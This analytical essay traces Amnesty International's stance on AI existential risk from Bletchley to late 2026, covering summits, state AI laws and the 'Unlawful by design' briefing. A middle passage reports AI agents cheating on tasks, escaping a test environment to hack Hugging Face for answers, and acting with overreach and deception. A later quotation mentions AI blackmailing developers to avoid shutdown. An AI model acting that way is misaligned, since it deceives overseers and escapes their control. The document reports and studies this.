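France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety to adoption, innovation and investment, and President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and the organisers sidelined the international scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI safety, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction, yet discussion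 of current harms was "also notably muted".

The version of the Paris statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website refers to enabling AI to be "human rights based", wording Amnesty would have looked for. Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement. People worried about catastrophe disliked it too, and one campaigner complained in Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) that the draft had "absolutely nothing" on the security risks of superintelligent AI.

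The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 no longer mentions either human rights or catastrophic risk (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Britain, support it. The declaration is mainly about access to AI, economic growth and skills, and it repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *India AI Summit* (2026) found that bias, exclusion from welfare and poor conditions for data workers were marginal or absent topics across more than 500 sessions. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticised the lack of any means of enforcement and the weak representation of civil society.

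So human rights did not gain when existential risk left the agenda. The timing of legislation also suggests this. In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted its AI treaty, the European Union gave final approval to its AI Act, and the second safety summit, still concerned with catastrophic risk, met in Seoul. By February 2026, when the summits no longer focused on catastrophe, IHRB was reporting that pressure from large technology companies was delaying and weakening the AI Act.

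Other factors also shaped these events. Both European texts were under negotiation before Bletchley, and Americans elected a president hostile to AI regulation between Seoul and Paris. Still, the sequence counts heavily against the idea that fear of extinction was the main obstacle to protecting rights. It does not rule out that British ministers in November 2023 found future dangers a more comfortable subject than their own benefits system. It also gives some support to Amnesty's complaint about industry, since investment and growth took over the agenda.

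### Did the companies want to be regulated?

Amnesty suspected that talk of catastrophe helped developers to escape regulation. This suspicion has some support, since the companies whose heads had urged Sunak to hold a summit came away with voluntary commitments. But fear of catastrophe also produced the most demanding proposals made at Bletchley, which a company looking for "free rein" would be unlikely to want. According to the UK government's summary, participants discussed presuming that models are dangerous until developers prove them safe, and giving governments a role in testing them during training.

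In 2024, California's legislature took AI companies' warnings seriously and considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for a weaker bill and, after amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

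Newsom vetoed the bill. Swoboda and colleagues recount that he worried about burdening the state's AI companies and objected that a law about the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove just as disruptive. The second objection is close to Amnesty's complaint about Bletchley. An argument about neglected systems helped to defeat a bill on catastrophic risk, so either concern can be used against the other.

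The laws that followed were milder. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, mainly make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and industry associations lobbied against it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules. In New York, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress.

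The companies' warnings about extinction gave legislators their best arguments for bills that most of the companies then fought or tried to soften, so the warnings would have been a poor way to avoid regulation. A simpler explanation is that many executives believe what they say about the danger but still do not want a state government to bind them. Their resistance makes Amnesty's demand for binding regulation look well founded, and it suggests that Amnesty and the safety campaigners have had some of the same opponents.

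### How speculative are the dangers now?

A speculative danger may still be worth preparing for. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price argued, much as Sunak had, that a bad enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That estimate is an opinion, but few people would ignore a 5% chance of a plane crashing. Price's argument does not settle how to divide a budget between an unlikely disaster and a certain injustice, though, which was closer to Amnesty's question.

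Some of what Bletchley's participants discussed as a future possibility has since happened. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so good at hacking that the company released it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

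The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. In curl, a very heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn noted in the technology publication Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model could successfully attack well-defended systems.

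There is also evidence of AI systems breaking rules. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The same article says that in July OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception.

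Gray Swan files its cheating test under "loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks. The label is defensible, because an agent that ignores its instructions is a small example of lost control. But an agent that steals test answers is still trying to pass the test, and these results show no ambition to take over anything. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested had tried to cheat, but the researchers did not assume that the models meant to deceive anyone. They also did not find that more capable models cheated more often, which suggests that training matters a good deal. They were more worried that capable models would cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

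For AI to cause extinction, several further things would have to be true. In the usual argument, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, an AI system acquires goals that conflict with human interests, seeks resources and its own survival as a means to them, becomes far more intelligent than people, and then defeats every attempt to stop it. In the incidents of 2026, agents pursued goals in ways their developers did not intend and sometimes evaded limits, which is relevant to the first steps of this argument. No test has shown a system that could withstand a determined human effort to stop it. The hacking results make a very damaging cyberattack more plausible but provide little evidence about humanity's survival.

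It is therefore still fair to call extinction "speculative", but the word never fit the rest of Bletchley's agenda as well. By late 2026, researchers were measuring AI agents' hacking ability and rule-breaking.

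## Has Amnesty's position changed since 2023?

Amnesty's public view of existential risk has barely changed since the Bletchley summit, but its targets and demands have changed considerably. In 2023 it worried most about the software that welfare offices and police forces use. It asked the makers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) to check their products for harm. By May 2026 it wanted governments to ban many of the best-known generative AI products, for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

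### From due diligence to bans

Amnesty International's *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2023) set out an early policy on generative AI, five months before the summit. Amnesty wanted developers to begin human rights due diligence at once, which means looking for actual and potential harms, disclosing them, and reducing or repairing them where appropriate. It also wanted them to consult academics, civil society and marginalised communities. The due diligence framework came from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set non-binding standards for companies.

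Amnesty also called for binding regulation of these models. On 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the summit, its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, opposed a push by France, Germany and Italy to leave foundation models to self-regulation under the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. Foundation models are the broad general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and they made up most of what the summit called frontier AI, so Amnesty evidently thought the most advanced systems needed rules. It disagreed with the summit about which of their dangers mattered and what else belonged on the agenda.

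Two months later, Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman wrote in *The Urgent but Difficult Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that the complexity of legislation should not delay protection from "the present and future harms of AI". The mention of future harms is weak evidence of a concession on existential risk, because they also hoped that governments would concentrate on "the most important present-day AI risks", and the dangers they described, such as predictive policing and the monitoring of migrants, already existed.

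Nolan and colleagues were more specific about remedies. They accepted that technical evaluations could be useful, particularly in testing for bias, but insisted that "bans and prohibitions cannot be off the table" for systems that by their nature violate people's rights, however accurate those systems were. They also wanted to stop companies from exporting a system to other countries after one jurisdiction had banned it, and found that the British, American and European approaches all failed to prevent this.

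### Paris, New Delhi and the "distraction"

The bluntest version of the distraction claim to carry Amnesty's name appeared in an op-ed in *Le Monde* just before the Paris summit. The English text, European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025), states, "The potential future existential risks posed by AI are a distraction." More than 100 organisations supported it. Anne Savinel-Barras, the president of Amnesty France, was one of the first four signatories, and Ileana Bello, the director of Amnesty Italy, also signed. The op-ed shows what two national sections were willing to endorse, but it is weaker evidence of the international organisation's considered view.

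The signatories listed present harms, including an Austrian employment service's algorithm that would not direct women towards jobs in IT, and OpenAI's payment of less than two dollars an hour to Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content. These cases show that AI hurts people now, but not why governments neglect the harm. The signatories did not try to show that fear of extinction had displaced anything. In the op-ed's opening lines, they complained instead that politicians see AI only in terms of "growth, productivity gains, and profit". By February 2025, that was a more plausible explanation for the neglect than fear of extinction.

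Satija, by then director of Amnesty's technology and human rights programme, seems to have adjusted her argument in this direction. In 2023 she had objected that speculation about existential threats came "at the expense of those experiencing the sharpest human rights impacts" of AI. In her statement on the Paris summit (Amnesty International, 2025), she repeated those words almost exactly, but this time she warned about "corporate interests" and did not mention existential threats. She also criticised the organisers for failing to help activists who needed visas, and called for human rights standards to apply while companies research, develop and test AI, as well as after release, a demand that many safety campaigners would share.

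But Amnesty had not dropped the older argument. After the summit, the Indian news site The Wire published an article by Amnesty's senior director of research and policy, who wrote that "existential doomsday narratives – primarily pushed by industry" had dominated the British and South Korean meetings, while states in Paris had talked about investment and national control of AI. In both cases, the director wrote, powerful actors shaped the discussion "without addressing any human rights harms".

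"Any" is too strong for Bletchley, where one roundtable discussed threats to human rights and equality. The comparison also weakens the distraction claim, since it implies that rights fared no better once governments had stopped talking about extinction. The article's best example is the European Commission's decision to abandon planned rules on AI liability after its leaders promised to cut red tape for business. In 2023 Amnesty had been unable to name a law that talk of extinction had prevented, and the one it could now name had been lost because of concerns about competitiveness.

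After the New Delhi summit, Erika Guevara Rosas, Amnesty's senior director for research, policy and campaigns, called AI summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections" in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments*. She blamed a race for power and economic growth, and did not mention existential risk. As evidence, she cited facial recognition in India and an automated system in the state of Telangana that Amnesty says excludes thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. She asked states for "clear prohibitions" on technologies incompatible with human rights.

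### *Unlawful by design*

Three months later Amnesty applied that demand to generative AI in *Unlawful by design* (May 2026), which also circulates under the title *Violations in the Shell*. The report is a legal analysis that compares popular products with international human rights law, using academic studies, reports by campaign groups, journalism, the companies' own documentation and Amnesty's earlier work. Amnesty's researchers did not test any models themselves.

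The products include ChatGPT, DALL-E, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Amnesty calls them "standalone" generative AI, meaning products that have their own interface and that companies develop and market solely for their ability to generate content. This excludes products such as a word processor with an optional writing assistant. The briefing also leaves out narrow systems such as facial recognition and predictive policing, because Amnesty has covered them elsewhere.

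The main argument concerns web scraping, in which automated software copies material from websites in bulk. Developers need enormous amounts of text and images to train large models, and scraping is the easiest way to get them. Amnesty cites reports that up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT came from Common Crawl, a repository of scraped web pages. These collections contain personal and sometimes very intimate information, and the people concerned seldom know or agree. Models can also leak this data. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal details from its training data by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

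Amnesty then cites Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. UN human rights bodies have said that states must regulate the personal data that private companies hold, and that information keeps some protection even after people share it publicly. Interference with privacy is permissible only if it is based on clear law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

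In Amnesty's view, bulk scraping fails this test for the same reason that facial recognition in public places does. To identify faces in a crowd, police need a huge database of images, usually gathered without consent, and Amnesty has long held that indiscriminate mass surveillance is never proportionate. It concludes that scraping "should be considered unlawful" where a developer does not disclose the sources of its training data and has no process for keeping personal data out. A product built on such scraping then conflicts with the right to privacy, however it is used.

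The briefing also covers discrimination, free expression and freedom of thought. Its evidence on discrimination is the most concrete. About 64% of Australian pharmacists are women, but when researchers asked DALL-E for pictures of Australian pharmacists, 69.7% of the figures were men and none had dark skin. Another study found that hateful content and racist stereotyping increased as training datasets grew. Amnesty is more tentative about freedom of thought, saying only that predictive text suggestions "may constitute coercion", though "coercion" seems too strong a word for autocomplete.

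On these grounds, Amnesty International asks states to prohibit standalone generative AI built on unlawful scraping. Its conclusion extends the prohibition to systems that have "demonstrated patterns of discrimination", though the corresponding recommendation to states does not. Amnesty also wants mandatory human rights assessments before deployment, environmental assessments of data centres, and effective remedies for victims.

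### Objections and the companies' replies

Much of the legal argument depends on the comparison with facial recognition, which is open to challenge. Facial recognition exists to identify individuals, whereas a company training a language model mostly wants general patterns and may not care who wrote a particular post. The leaks show that the intrusion is real, but Amnesty does not establish that it is as serious as surveillance. A proportionality test also has to consider what an interference achieves, and Amnesty barely discusses in the briefing how people benefit from these products.

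The authorities have not settled the question either. Amnesty points out that in January 2024 Italy's data protection agency accused OpenAI of breaking European privacy law, and that Poland opened an investigation, but neither is a finding. Amnesty also cites a German judgment against OpenAI, but that case concerned copyright in musical works.

Amnesty is also inconsistent about what it wants to ban. The briefing defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data", so a developer could presumably comply by filtering out personal data. The press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*, shortens the definition to bulk collection of training data through the web. Filtering would not satisfy that definition, and almost any large language model would be illegal.

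The restriction to standalone products is also odd. If the violation lies in how a company trained the model, it doesn't matter whether people use it through a chatbot or a word processor. Amnesty cites small language models, trained on limited and specialised data, as proof that the industry has alternatives, but it doesn't show that they could do the same work, and small models can also be trained on scraped data.

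Some of the evidence is dated. The press release lists GPT-3, released in 2020, among the models Amnesty researched. Amnesty can say only that GPT-5's developers "highly likely" used similar data, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data. OpenAI is responsible for that gap, and Amnesty can fairly criticize its secrecy. But Amnesty is responsible for another weakness in the briefing, where it still cites Foxglove's 2021 accusation about disabled benefit claimants as evidence that fraud-detection software discriminates, although Foxglove has withdrawn the accusation.

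Amnesty wrote to ten companies before publishing the briefing. Google, DeepSeek, Stability AI, Midjourney and VMware had not replied by the time it came out. Meta said it lacked the time for a detailed response and sent links to its policies and human rights reports. Microsoft and Amazon, which Amnesty had asked about the environment, described their assessments and their plans to save water and energy. Intel said it might not control every use of its products but held customers to its standards.

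In Amnesty's summary of the companies' replies, only OpenAI's dealt with training data. OpenAI said it excluded sources that aggregate large amounts of personal information and trained its models to refuse requests for private details. Amnesty responded that it had not verified these claims and that they did not "directly impact the findings". The first point is reasonable, but the second is hard to accept. The briefing itself defines scraping as unlawful only where protection is missing, so whether OpenAI's filters work is central to the case against it.

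Despite these problems, the briefing marks a large change from 2023. Nolan and Maryam had complained that Bletchley's focus on frontier AI left out simpler systems. In the 2026 briefing, Amnesty itself left those systems out and demanded a ban that would cover several of the leading model families, a far stricter measure than anything governments agreed at Bletchley. The ban would poorly serve people who want to halt frontier development for fear of catastrophe, though they might welcome the result. Because it targets scraping, it would remove a harmless image generator from the market but allow a model that can help design a pathogen, provided its developer had licensed the data.

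### Warfare and children

In June 2026 Amnesty and other organisations published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, which came closer to the subjects that worry safety researchers. It refers to reports that the American and Israeli militaries struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours, with AI tools speeding up the choice of targets. It names Anthropic's Claude as one of the systems involved, citing an NBC investigation, but says that much about AI's precise role is unclear.

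The signatories want states to stop using AI, including large language models, in military targeting. They reject the usual safeguard of a "human in the loop", a person who approves each decision, because someone reviewing targets quickly may accept whatever the machine recommends. Their immediate concern is a present harm, large-scale killing by systems that people cannot properly supervise, but many at Bletchley would have recognised the worry about human control.

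Amnesty's statement also quotes Anthropic's warning that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In 2023 Amnesty had treated industry warnings mainly as a way for companies to shape the rules, but here it used one as evidence. Amnesty also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about military uses of their models, and only OpenAI had replied by the time the statement appeared.

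In July Amnesty joined more than 50 organisations and experts in a statement on children. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) reports that the signatories want companies to show that systems affecting children are safe before putting them on the market. Participants at Bletchley had discussed a similar burden of proof for frontier models. The coalition had different reasons, mainly manipulative design and the commercial use of children's data, but a regulator able to enforce one rule would have much of what it needs to enforce the other.

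### Other human rights voices

By autumn 2026, some prominent people in human rights were speaking about existential risk in a way Amnesty had not. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared the fear of "industry insiders" that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. He called for "cast iron guarantees" and planned to urge companies to reduce the danger (Reuters, 2026, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*). He wanted the guarantees in place "before it is too late" (Raja, 2026, *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief*).

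Türk was at least as critical of the companies as Amnesty is. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI" and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He also said that an AI system is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, and asked the countries involved in developing AI to agree on red lines. Amnesty had presented fear of catastrophe and deference to industry as parts of the same problem, whereas Türk accepted the insiders' warning and took it as a reason to limit their power.

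A week later the American digital rights group Fight for the Future, known for campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, took much the same position. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, said that the industry could not regulate itself but that people should believe its warnings about the danger. She wanted strict rules to hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm. A declaration from The Elders, a group of former political leaders, likewise lists mass surveillance and discrimination alongside biological, chemical and nuclear risks that "could be catastrophic".

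Others went further in late September, when more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Supporters included members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups, as Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reports. The Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, also ran a blog post entitled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, a headline one would have expected in 2023 from a group concerned with catastrophic risk.

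It is unclear whether Amnesty signed the call for a moratorium. It also does not appear to have answered Türk or made its own statement about existential risk between September and early December 2026. It may disagree with him or have had other priorities.
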